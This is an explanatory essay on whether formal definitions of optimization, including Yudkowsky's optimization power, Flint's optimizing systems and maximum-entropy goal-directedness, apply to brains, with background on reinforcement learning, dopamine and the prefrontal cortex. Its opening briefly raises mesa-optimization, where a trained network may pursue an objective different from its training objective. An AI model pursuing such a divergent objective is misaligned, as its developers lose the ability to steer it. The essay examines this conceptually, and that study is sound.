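# Whether formal definitions of optimization apply to brains as well as to machine learners

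## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

In mathematics, optimization means finding the input that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, use the word more widely. They say that a chess program optimizes, and that a company, a person or a trained neural network may too, because each pushes events towards some outcomes and away from others. Several of these writers have tried to define this looser sense. Their definitions don't specify what an optimizer is made of, so in principle they should apply to a brain as readily as to a program, though it is less obvious whether they do in practice.

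The question came up in August 2020, when Adam Scholl posted a summary of the neuroscientist Matt Botvinick's interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast to an online forum for alignment research. Botvinick directed neuroscience research at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) had proposed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, trains the prefrontal cortex to work as a second learning system in its own right. Scholl took this to be a case of mesa-optimization. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) and means that a training process (the base optimizer) produces a network that is itself an optimizer (the mesa-optimizer). Alignment researchers worry about this because the network's objective may differ from the training objective. Scholl reasoned that if mesa-optimization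 routinely occurs in brains, training may strongly tend to produce it in machines as well.

Other researchers disputed his reading. Scholl also noted in a footnote that neuroscientists commonly hold the prefrontal cortex disproportionately responsible for human behaviour that one might reasonably call "optimization". His post links to two essays that define the word, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) and Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), but he did not work out how either definition applies to the brain.

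The answer depends on the definition. Suppose a mouse runs through a maze and reaches some food. Yudkowsky's measure is based on how small a share of the possible outcomes would have been at least as good for the mouse as the one it reached. Flint would treat the mouse, maze and food as one system, move the mouse to another corridor halfway through, and see whether it still gets to the food. *Risks from Learned Optimization* counts the mouse's brain as an optimizer only if it searches through possible plans and scores them by some objective.

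These tests can give different results. Flint counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a weak optimizing system, though nothing in the ball or the valley compares one path with another. So the claim that the prefrontal cortex optimizes could be true in one sense and false in another, and an experiment that supports one version of the claim may be irrelevant to the other.

### Reinforcement learning and the two-armed bandit

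Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A learner, or "agent", starts in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (which may be zero) and moves to a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. If a mouse turns left at a certain fork seven times out of ten, its policy there is 0.7 left and 0.3 right.

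The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If γ is 0.9 and a drop of juice is worth 1, juice on the next step adds 1 to the value of the present state. Juice one step after that adds 0.9, and juice two steps after adds 0.81. Value also depends on the policy, so a fork has a higher value for a mouse that tends to turn toward the juice.

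Reinforcement learning methods can be model-free or model-based. A model-free method learns directly from experience which actions lead to reward. A model-based method also uses an internal picture of how the task works, such as a map of a maze, so it can find a good route the agent has never taken.

The two-armed bandit is about the simplest task in which an agent has to learn while it acts. The agent repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, each with an unknown probability of paying off. Suppose the left arm pays 25% of the time and the right arm 75%. If an agent tries each arm once, there is a one in sixteen chance that the left arm pays and the right arm doesn't. If the agent then always picks the arm with the better average so far, it will never try the right arm again, because the right arm's average is zero and the left arm's will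 always stay above zero. A good agent therefore has to explore by sometimes trying the arm that looks worse, but it also has to stop exploring at some point, or it wastes pulls.

Researchers measure how well an agent handles this trade-off by its cumulative regret, the expected reward it has lost by pulling the poorer arm. In the example, each left pull adds 0.5 to the regret, so ten of them add 5. A variant of the task links the arms so that their probabilities always add up to 1. A run of losses on the left arm is then good evidence that the right arm is better, and an agent that has learned the link can settle on the better arm much sooner. Neuroscientists like bandit tasks because animals can do them. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues simulated, a monkey chose between two targets by moving its eyes to one of them, and the reward was juice.

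### Reward prediction error

An agent needs some way to improve its estimates of value. In the 1980s Sutton and Barto introduced temporal-difference learning, which does this at every step by calculating a reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent is leaving, s′ is the state it enters, r is the reward it receives on the way, and V is its current estimate of a state's value. The error δ is positive when the outcome is better than the agent expected and negative when it is worse. The agent then adds αδ to V(s), where α is the learning rate, which moves the estimate a small part of the way towards the new evidence.

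A monkey sees a light, then a lever, presses the lever and gets juice worth 1. Partway through training, it values the light at 0.5 and the lever at 0.8. No juice arrives on the step from light to lever, so with γ = 0.9 the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the light rises from 0.5 to 0.522.

The estimate rose although the monkey received no juice on that step, because the value of the lever took the place of the juice. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* gives the intuition that if value suddenly rises, and the rise was predictable, then the earlier states were undervalued. Learning this way lets an agent connect events far apart in time while comparing only neighbouring moments.

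After long training, the lever reaches a value of 1 and the light 0.9. The error on the step from light to lever is now 0.9 × 1 − 0.9, which is zero, and the error when the juice arrives is 1 + 0 − 1, also zero. The light still comes as a surprise, so if waiting for it has a value of about 0, its appearance produces an error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error is −1 at the moment it should have come. Over training, then, the positive error moves from the juice back to the light, a pattern that drew neuroscientists' attention.

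### Weights, activations and attractors

An artificial neural network has many simple units that each add up their inputs and pass on a number. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units, and the activations are the numbers the units pass on. Training changes the weights, usually by tiny amounts over many examples, whereas the activations change with every new input. In a brain, synapse strengths correspond roughly to weights, and the firing of neurons corresponds roughly to activations.

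In a recurrent network, the activations at one step feed back in as inputs at the next, so the network retains a trace of what has happened to it. For example, a single unit's new activation might be 0.9 times its old one plus an input, which is +1 when the left arm of a bandit pays and −1 when it doesn't. If the activation starts at 0, two wins followed by two losses take it to 1, 1.9, 0.71 and then −0.36. Suppose the network also has a matching unit for the right arm, still at 0 because nobody has pulled that arm, and picks the arm with the higher activation. It then switches to the right arm after the second loss.

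The strategy is crude, but no weight changed. Behaviour can change while the weights stay fixed, so a researcher can find out where learning takes place by freezing the weights, presenting a new problem and checking whether performance still improves. When Wang and colleagues ran this test on their model of the prefrontal cortex, performance did improve.

The same kind of unit can illustrate some ideas from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time. A system's state space is the set of all its possible states. For one unit this is a number line, and for two units it is a plane. An attractor is a set of states towards which the system moves from anywhere in a larger surrounding region, called the basin of attraction. If a unit has a weight of 0.5 on its own past activation and a constant input of 1, each step halves the distance between its activation and 2,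 so 2 is an attractor. Starting from 0, the activation goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2. Starting from 10, it goes to 6, 4, 3 and on towards 2. If something pushes it to 7 along the way, it moves back towards 2.

If the weight is changed to 1 and the input is removed, the unit holds whatever number it has. If it is then pushed from 3 to 5, it stays at 5. It is a perfect memory, but it has no tendency to return to any particular value. The difference between these two units matters a good deal for Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization*, because he says that his optimizing systems are dynamical systems with one or more attractors. An attractor need not be a single point, since a system can also settle into a loop of states that it repeats forever.

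### Dopamine and the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex lies at the front of the brain, behind the forehead. All mammals have one, but its regions differ across species. According to *An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making*, the rodent version consists mainly of the orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate regions. Primates have further regions on the sides, and humans have an area at the very front, involved in reasoning, that apparently has no counterpart in monkeys. Most recordings from single neurons come from rodents and monkeys, so applying their results to human planning requires some caution.

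The basal ganglia, which lie beneath the cortex, are a group of nuclei that all vertebrates share. The prefrontal cortex sends signals to the largest of these nuclei, the striatum, and the signals return to the cortex through the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. Activity can therefore travel in loops, which is one reason to model the whole circuit as a recurrent network.

The relevant dopamine neurons are in two neighbouring areas of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra pars compacta. They act on the striatum and the prefrontal cortex, among other places.

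On the standard account, short bursts and pauses in the firing of these neurons carry the reward prediction error. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* even equates their firing rate with δ in the formula above. The signal changes the strength of synapses in the striatum, so an action that turned out better than expected becomes more likely next time. In machine learning terms, dopamine adjusts the weights, which improves the policy.

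The main evidence comes from recordings in macaques that Schultz, Dayan and Montague published in 1997. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted a reward. They did not react to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to come. This pattern closely matches the trained monkey in the worked example.

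The neurons' response also depends on when the reward arrives. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* reports that when a reward is late, the neurons pause at the moment it was due and fire when it arrives. *Timing and expectation of reward* reports that when a reward is early, they fire at once but do not pause at the usual time. The early reward seems to cancel the prediction, which a simple model that kept predicting the reward at its usual time would not reproduce.

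Recordings alone can't show that dopamine causes learning. Better evidence comes from blocking, which Leon Kamin first demonstrated in rats. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the rat learns almost nothing about the light. The tone already predicts the food fully, so the error is zero and nothing drives learning. Steinberg and colleagues repeated this setup but used light pulses to activate the rats' dopamine neurons, and the rats did learn about the added cue. Other experimenters suppressed the neurons and got the effect of a negative error. Dudhabhate and Costa count the basic finding among the most replicated in neuroscience.

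The account has limits. Dopamine neurons differ according to where they project, and the activity of many does not resemble a prediction error. The match is best in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the lower part of the striatum. Even there, a 2013 study found that dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the classical formula does not predict. Some researchers think these ramps reflect motivation or value itself. Others keep the formula and assume that value rises more and more steeply near the goal, which is enough to produce a ramp.

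Another problem with the theory is more directly relevant to the prefrontal cortex. In the theory's original form, estimates change only through rewards and cues that the animal has directly experienced. But when a monkey discovers that one of two targets no longer gives a reward, its dopamine neurons respond differently to the other target the next time it appears, before the monkey has tried it again. Wang and colleagues list this among the results that the original theory has trouble explaining.

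## Optimization power: how small a target was hit

Yudkowsky first stated his measure in September 2008, in a short essay called *Optimization*, and expanded on it a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs three inputs. The outcome space is the set of everything that could have happened. A weighting, which mathematicians call a measure, gives each of those outcomes a size. In the simplest case all the sizes are equal, and weighing outcomes comes down to counting them. The preference ordering ranks the outcomes from worse to better. If x is the outcome that actually came about, its optimization power is

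OP(x) = −log₂(number of outcomes ranked at least as high as x / number of all outcomes)

The fraction is the chance that a random draw from the outcome space would do at least as well as x. The logarithm converts it into bits, and each extra bit means a target half the size. A process that hits a one-in-a-million target has a score of about 20 bits. Yudkowsky uses the logarithm because the fractions become extremely small. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

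Suppose a librarian has to put ten shuffled books in alphabetical order. They can stand in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and only one is right, so a perfect shelf scores log₂(3,628,800) = 21.8 bits. Suppose also that the preference ordering depends only on how many pairs of books are out of order. If only two neighbouring books are the wrong way round, her shelf ties with the eight others that have one such mistake. Ten orders are then at least as good as hers (these nine and the perfect one), so her target is one in 362,880, or 18.5 bits. Exactly reverse order scores 0 bits, because every possible order is at least as good.

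Scores for independent tasks add up. If she perfectly sorts two trolleys of ten books each, the total is 43.6 bits. A machine can therefore raise its total by repeating the same easy job, so a fair comparison between two optimizers has to give both the same job.

The formula doesn't depend on how the outcome came about. Yudkowsky uses the term "optimization processes" partly to include natural selection, which has no mind. But he does require a consistent ranking. If gene variant A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a population that cycles through them isn't moving up any preference ordering, so he does not count the cycling as optimization.

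He also connects the measure to entropy, roughly the number of states a system might be in. Physical entropy never falls overall. If someone forces a switch of unknown position to "on", they remove one bit of uncertainty about the switch but add at least one bit elsewhere, for instance in a photon of waste heat. The world still moves up their preference ordering, because they care about the switch and not about the photon. A brain can do the same for its owner while giving off plenty of heat.

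### When it pays to call something an optimizer

Unlike a librarian, a mouse can't explain what it wants, and an observer who chooses its preference ordering after seeing the outcome can make anything look optimized. For example, even a random-looking sequence of thirty coin flips counts as 30 bits of optimization if the observer decides afterwards that a mind wanted exactly that sequence.

Yudkowsky's safeguard is a test based on message length. Stating a system's goal and how well it achieves that goal must shorten the total description of what it does. Suppose someone wants to record how twenty trolleys of books ended up on the shelves. Listing twenty arbitrary orders takes 20 × 21.8 = 436 bits. If the librarian sorted them all, one could instead record that she wants alphabetical order and always achieves it. If that statement takes 100 bits, it saves 336. For only one trolley, it would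 be 78 bits longer than listing the order.

A commenter on *Optimization* objected that we could explain any behaviour as optimizing something unless we limit the preferences we consider. Yudkowsky replied that most things worth calling optimizers have preferences that last longer than the gap between our observations. We can then infer the preferences from early observations and test that inference against later ones.

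A further condition is that no description without goals works better. A coin that always lands heads can be described without saying that it wants heads. Goals become useful when an observer can't predict a system's steps in detail but can predict where it will end up, even if someone interferes. For example, it was easier to predict that the chess computer Deep Blue would win than to predict its moves.

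Yudkowsky calls this an epistemic criterion, meaning that it depends on what the observer knows. A sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of a human as wanting anything, since it could model the brain like the moving parts of a machine. So by this test, a brain could stop being an optimizer as neuroscience improves, even if the brain itself didn't change. The number of bits doesn't depend on the observer's skill, provided everyone agrees on the three inputs.

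*Agents and Devices* (2018) formalizes the comparison between describing a system as an agent with a goal and describing it as a device that reacts to inputs. A falling stone is a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because both descriptions are about equally simple. The most interesting case for brains is the policy network of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which can play well even without the program's tree search. A mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. This strongly favors describing the network as an agent, although it only reacts to the current board.

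Even then, the description may not be unique. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means predicting a thing by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. In the mathematical account in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), taking this stance is optional, and a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many different ways.

### Objections to the measure

The score depends heavily on which outcomes one counts. If each of the ten books could also stand upside down, the outcome space would be 2¹⁰ times larger, and the same perfect shelf would score 31.8 bits instead of 21.8, though the librarian would have done hardly any more work. Equal weights don't correct for this, because they don't reflect how rarely anyone shelves a book upside down.

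Yudkowsky describes the weights as the probabilities that outcomes would have had without optimization, which form a baseline distribution. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) argued that finding those probabilities is practically the entire problem. Getting a water bottle is trivial if one is next to you and extremely hard if you have to make it from raw matter, and the measure can show that difference only if the baseline contains it.

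For a simple system, a researcher can find the baseline by experiment, for example by leaving the trolley alone and seeing what order the books end up in. Choosing a baseline is harder for brains. A researcher could remove the prefrontal cortex, stop it from learning, or replace the animal's choices with random ones, and each would give a different baseline and therefore a different number of bits.

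Several commenters also objected that the formula leaves out time, the number of attempts and the resources used, so the "best" optimizer would usually be a program that tries every possibility. Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) prompted a long argument about this. One participant pointed out that the score applies to a particular system, including its hardware and its deadline. A program that is still searching when time runs out has achieved nothing and gets no bits. This works for real systems, but it means that an algorithm has no optimization power apart from the machine it runs on.

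Yudkowsky had already proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used, and he calls the result intelligence. By this measure he considers evolution stupid by human standards, even though it produced butterflies. The terminology remains unsettled. *Optimization*, a page by the agent-theory group Dovetail, uses "optimization power" only for optimization per unit of time, just as physicists define power as energy per unit of time.

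Armstrong objected that the measure shows how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. If half of all solutions are 99% as good as the best one, a single bit of optimization gets nearly all the possible value, and another hundred bits add almost nothing. A commenter replied that this is a fact about the problem, which leaves little room for improvement. I find a different example from the same discussion harder to dismiss.

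Systems that score equal numbers of bits aren't necessarily equally capable. For example, one can set up a subtraction problem and the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true so that a random guess has the same chance of solving each. Solving either then earns the same score, but subtraction is trivial, while nobody has found an efficient general method for the logical problem.

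Yudkowsky also treats a high score as evidence that an optimizer was at work, and a commenter compared this to the fallacy behind p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is operating. It doesn't account for how likely the result would be under the rival explanation. If the librarian never makes mistakes, a shelf with one mistake is evidence that somebody else sorted it, even though it scores 18.5 bits. To judge whether she sorted it, one has to compare the probability of this exact arrangement with and without her. The objection is right about inference, but the score still describes the outcome.

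A program can now play checkers provably correctly, and one commenter suggested that playing checkers must then require no optimization power, since the program runs as predictably as water flows downhill. Others replied that knowing the solution doesn't remove the optimization that produces it. Against a baseline of random legal moves, the program's wins score the same whether or not anyone has proved its moves correct. The score falls only if the observer includes the program itself in the baseline. Yudkowsky allows for something similar when he separates optimization power from impressiveness, since people find a solution unimpressive when their own minds reach it without effort.

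### Repairs: a baseline distribution and utilities

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces counting with an explicit baseline distribution p:

OP(x) = −log₂(probability, under p, of an outcome ranked at least as high as x)

If the previous shift leaves the books sorted half the time, a sorted shelf scores 1 bit instead of 21.8. An action a may lead to several outcomes, so its score is the average of their scores, weighted by probability, OP(a) = Σ pₐ(x) OP(x), where pₐ(x) is the probability of outcome x given action a.

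This average is above zero even when outcomes are random. If heads is better than tails, a fair coin scores 1 bit half the time and 0 bits the other half, which makes 0.5 on average. A librarian who shelves ten books at random averages a little over one bit. Anyone who scores an animal this way should therefore also calculate the average for an animal that chooses at random.

Engineers have begun to use similar arithmetic for AI systems. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) scores software that shortlists tools for a language model by log₂(observed success rate / success rate by chance). If one tool in a hundred is right and the shortlist has ten, the success rate by chance is 10%, so software that always includes the right tool scores 3.3 bits. Software that lists all hundred tools also always includes the right one, but scores 0 bits. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) gives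 the example of a component that raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰. This component scores 90 bits, although it looks useless on a graph of success rates.

A ranking also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The natural remedy is to use utilities, numbers that express how good each outcome is. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries replacing the share of probability with a share of expected utility, counted upwards from the worst outcome w:

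OP(x) = −log₂(Σ p(y)[u(y) − u(w)] over outcomes y at least as good as x / the same sum over all outcomes)

Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 10. The best one accounts for 10/11 of the total, so reaching it scores only 0.14 bits, against 1.58 on the original measure. Adding an outcome with a utility of minus one million and no chance of happening raises that score to about 1.58 bits. According to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low. The formula actually raises it towards the original measure, but an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score at all.

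A sequel three months later set out six requirements for a measure based on utilities. It should vary smoothly with the probabilities and utilities. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them should not change it. It should be zero when an action doesn't change expected utility, and higher for actions with higher expected utility. The score for choosing between two actions at random should be the average of their scores.

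Yudkowsky's measure fails three of these. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that always gives the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives the worst or best outcome with equal probability scores higher, at 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is 2.

The sequel proved that the measures meeting all six requirements are just expected utility with a new zero point and unit. The simplest is

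OP(a) = (expected utility under a − expected utility under p) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂))

where x₁ is some fixed reference outcome and x₂ a worse one. People often call this an impossibility result, but it becomes one only with an informal seventh requirement, that the measure should offer some insight that expected utility doesn't. The unit may depend on the baseline and the utilities in complicated ways, so there is still a little room for a more interesting measure.

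Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging requirement. His score is the smallest change to the baseline distribution that would have produced a result at least as good, so an action gets no credit for changes that don't improve the result. He measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions. But an action that makes the single best outcome certain scores infinitely many bits if the baseline allowed any other outcome.

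### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from behaviour instead of outcomes. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is a numerical version of Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it.

The calculation begins with a utility function that the system might be pursuing. For each level of success, it finds the policy that reaches that level while being as random as possible in every other respect. For a single choice, these policies pick each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy picks the best action more and more reliably. MEG is the accuracy of the best-fitting policy of this kind, minus the accuracy of a random guess:

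MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(action taken) − log(1 / number of actions)]

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and has an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing has an average of −0.69, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69. These figures use natural logarithms. In bits, the two MEG values are 0.28 and 1.

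With a random mouse as the baseline, Yudkowsky's measure gives 1 bit for getting the cheese and 0 for missing it. The four mice below show how much the two measures differ.

| Mouse | Average optimization power (bits) | MEG (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0.5 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0 | 1 |

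The last mouse gets the maximum score for goal-directedness because its failures are too regular to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such scores a negative sign.

MEG also tends to be higher when the target is smaller. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid with a cliff along one edge while wind sometimes blew it off course. When the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the MEG of the optimal policy fell because more policies now did well. When they had the calculation search for the utility function instead of supplying it, MEG stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, which made its goal appear narrower.

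The result depends on which variables one examines. For example, any deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions if the set of possible utility functions is broad enough. The calculation also requires trying different policies in the environment, which is easy in a grid and much harder with a living animal.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that earlier measures, including MEG, mix up goals with ability, since a weak agent may still be trying as hard as it can. They therefore divide the agent's improvement over random behaviour by the improvement it would make if it used its abilities fully. An agent scores 0.5 if it builds a 16 cm tower when random stacking would give 15 cm and full use of its abilities would give 17 cm. In March and April 2025 they tested eight language models and found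 that most scored below 1. The models often measured a block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

A mouse can also fail because it is mistaken. If it runs straight to where the food was yesterday, a measure based on where the food is today will underrate it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this problem in language models by examining their internal representations, then comparing their actions with both the situation as the models represent it and the actual situation.

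Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such repair can succeed. They replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so that random movement and pursuit look the same. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that MEG is zero for a goal the system cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard answer that whether the mouse affects this goal depends on how the observer models the situation. They also ask how anyone could tell whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective property of the system. Yudkowsky's measure also requires an observer to choose the outcomes, the baseline and the preference ordering before calculating a brain's optimization power in bits.

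## Optimizing systems: returning to a target after disturbance

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of states into a smaller set of target states, and still does so if something disturbs it on the way. This definition needs neither a preference ordering nor a baseline distribution.

Flint calls the system's state space its configuration space. The system moves from a larger set of configurations, the basin of attraction, toward a smaller one, the target set. A disturbance is an outside change to the system's state during this movement. Afterwards the system must still move toward the same target set, though it may end up at a different member of it.

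Flint illustrates this with people building a house. A sealed chamber holds the builders, their food and beds, a power supply, the materials and a blueprint. Left alone, this system tends to produce a house. If someone takes down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it the next day. The basin contains every arrangement with healthy builders and usable materials, and the target set contains the arrangements in which the house matches the blueprint. A disturbance big enough to leave no builders would push the system over the edge of its basin, which is when Flint says an optimizing system "dies".

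The chamber would eventually run out of power and everything in it would decay, so strictly speaking no such system keeps its tendency forever. Flint suggests assuming an outside power source, or requiring the tendency to last only until some time T.

### The square root of two

His simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, which means taking repeated steps downhill on some function. The function here is (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2 and positive otherwise. Its slope is 4x(x² − 2), so with a step size of 0.05 the program replaces x each time with

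x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2)

From a starting guess of 1.0, this gives 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, approaching √2, which is about 1.414. If someone then overwrites the 1.410 with 1.8 while the program is running, the next values are 1.354, 1.399 and 1.411. The program has no code for detecting interference. It recovers because each step starts from the current value of x. Most software doesn't recover this way. If someone overwrites a variable that a web server is using to answer a request, the server will probably crash or send the wrong answer.

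Some starting points lie outside the basin. Starting at −1 leads to −√2, the other point where the function is zero. Starting at 0 produces no movement, because the slope there is zero. Starting at 10 leads to −186 and then to about 1.3 million, and the values keep growing.

Flint's own program uses a much smaller step, 0.001. It takes longer but has a wider basin, so a first guess of 10 reaches √2, and only guesses more than about 22.4 from zero diverge. He writes that the first guess can be any number, which isn't quite right, since −1 and 0 still fail to reach √2. But the example still fits the definition, which requires only that the basin be larger than the target set.

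With the step size of 0.05, the basin of √2 is split into several separate stretches of the number line. A start at 3 leads to −√2, but a start at 3.4 overshoots twice and ends at √2. Basins are much more irregular in systems with many dimensions. The Santa Fe Institute describes work by Yuanzhao Zhang and Steven Strogatz, who argue that the basins of such systems should look like octopuses, with long tentacles. A system like that might return to its target after a large push in one direction but not after a tiny push in another.

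### Three scales

Flint describes optimizing systems on three scales. One is robustness, which covers how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. A self-driving car can cope if someone moves it to another street, but probably not if they change critical bits in its computer's memory. The square-root program is robust only to changes in x.

Duality is the extent to which one can separate the part doing the optimizing from the part it acts on. A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic, while a tree has no such division. The robot can cope if the vase is displaced, but small damage to the robot may stop the whole process.

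A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target without making it any worse at reaching its target. In the square-root program, flipping a single bit can turn the stored 2 into a 3, and x then settles at √3. A robot is retargetable in the same way, because its goal is stored in a few memory cells. No microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. A tree is somewhere in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genes in all its cells at once.

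Readers found problems with the scales. A well-built AI should survive a failed server or a corrupted disk, so fragility is a poor way to identify the part that optimizes. Flint agreed that we can't use duality to determine whether a system contains something like an AI. Another reader pointed out that flicking an off switch is a tiny disturbance, yet it ends a powerful AI's optimizing. He argued that one must already know which part does the optimizing to measure the size of disturbances usefully. He preferred to define optimization by the computation a system carries out.

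### Two differences from Yudkowsky

Flint contrasts his definition with Yudkowsky's optimization power, which starts with a mind or process that acts on the world and has preferences about it. Flint treats the whole system as one object and doesn't assume it can be divided into an optimizer and a world. He takes this partly from Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski's work on embedded agency, which concerns agents made of the same stuff as their surroundings. An agent that treats itself as separate from the world has trouble reasoning about changes to its own thinking.

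The other difference is that Flint looks for robustness, while Yudkowsky looks for improbability. If ten books land on a shelf in alphabetical order by luck, the outcome scores 21.8 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, the same as if a librarian had sorted them. Flint's test involves swapping a few books during the process. A librarian would put them back in order, but another random shuffle almost certainly wouldn't.

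A system can also score 0 bits and still pass Flint's test. A ball that always rolls to the bottom of a valley scores 0 bits if the baseline distribution already includes gravity, but it passes Flint's test because it rolls back when someone pushes it up the side.

### Which systems qualify

The ball is only a weak optimizing system. It will still end up at the bottom if someone changes its position or speed, but not if they turn it into a cube. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the robot can lift the ball over it, so the system can recover from far more kinds of disturbance. It can also fail in new ways, for instance if someone cuts a wire. Flipping the sign in one calculation might make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint concludes that optimization is a matter of degree, ranging from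 the ball alone to the ball with a capable robot.

Flint imagines a sealed cube, 100 metres on each side, containing soil, air and a single tree. Nearly all possible arrangements of the atoms inside are a shapeless gas. The basin contains the rare arrangements with a living tree or a viable seed, and the target set contains those with a fully grown tree. Losing a branch changes the tree's final shape but not its tendency to grow. Flint says the tree will sprout a new trunk even if someone cuts it off at the base.

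Natural selection explains where the tree came from, but it isn't something inside the cube that makes this tree grow. DNA is a more plausible candidate for the optimizer, but every cell has its own copy, and a copy does nothing without the rest of the cell and the tree that feeds it. Flint therefore counts the tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent. One reader questioned the claim that the tree is not an agent. A tree grows towards light and water and drops its leaves in time for winter, and the lack of a separate optimizer inside it doesn't settle whether it is an agent.

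According to Flint, billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because moving one ball while the others are rolling changes where they all come to rest. That is true if the target is a particular final layout. But if the target set is "all the balls are still", friction brings them there from any motion, however someone disturbs them on the way, so the table seems to meet the definition taken literally.

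Flint first says a satellite is not an optimizing system because, after a push, it follows a new orbit and does not tend to return to the old one. Later in the essay he contradicts this by listing a satellite as an example of a system that settles into a loop, but his first answer is better. A reader replied that thin air slows many satellites until they fall, so they are optimizing systems if the target is wreckage on the ground. If a satellite has thrusters that hold it in its orbit, the orbit is the target and the drag is a disturbance. Whether a satellite counts as an optimizing system therefore depends on the target one considers and on where one draws the system's boundary.

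Flint also rules out a feed-forward network that recognizes faces. He doesn't explain why, but the reason is probably that numbers pass through the network only once, so if someone overwrites an activation halfway, the later layers work with the wrong number. Training the same network is different because gradient descent on the weights can recover from a change, much as the square-root program does.

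### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan had already devised two cases that a good definition should handle. His post *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* argues against the idea that a system optimizes for something if there is more of that thing than there would be with the system missing or randomly scrambled. It would be silly to call the cap on a water bottle an optimizer, but it fits this description because it keeps the water in the bottle, and the arrangements with all the water inside are a tiny share of the possible ones.

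Filan admitted that Yudkowsky could exclude the bottle cap, since describing it as a rigid object of a certain shape is simpler than describing it as having a goal. He was uneasy about relying on this, because a program might optimize badly in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its code, and it should still count as an optimizer. So he also considered his liver, which has no simple description. Without it he would die and earn nothing, so it raises his bank balance, but it seems absurd to say that it optimizes for his income.

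Flint does not count the capped bottle of water as an optimizing system because its target set is no smaller than its basin. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there. If someone moves a molecule out, nothing brings it back.

A reader objected that Flint had simply chosen a small basin. She imagined a cap that lets water molecules in but not out (a real one would need a power source). In a sealed room, this cap would eventually collect all the water, yet the bottle would still not count as an optimizing system if one defined the basin as "all the water is inside". Flint's essay contains an answer. If molecules outside tended to return, the states with water outside would belong to the basin, making the basin larger than the target set. So an observer who has fixed the system and the target should find the basin by watching what the system does.

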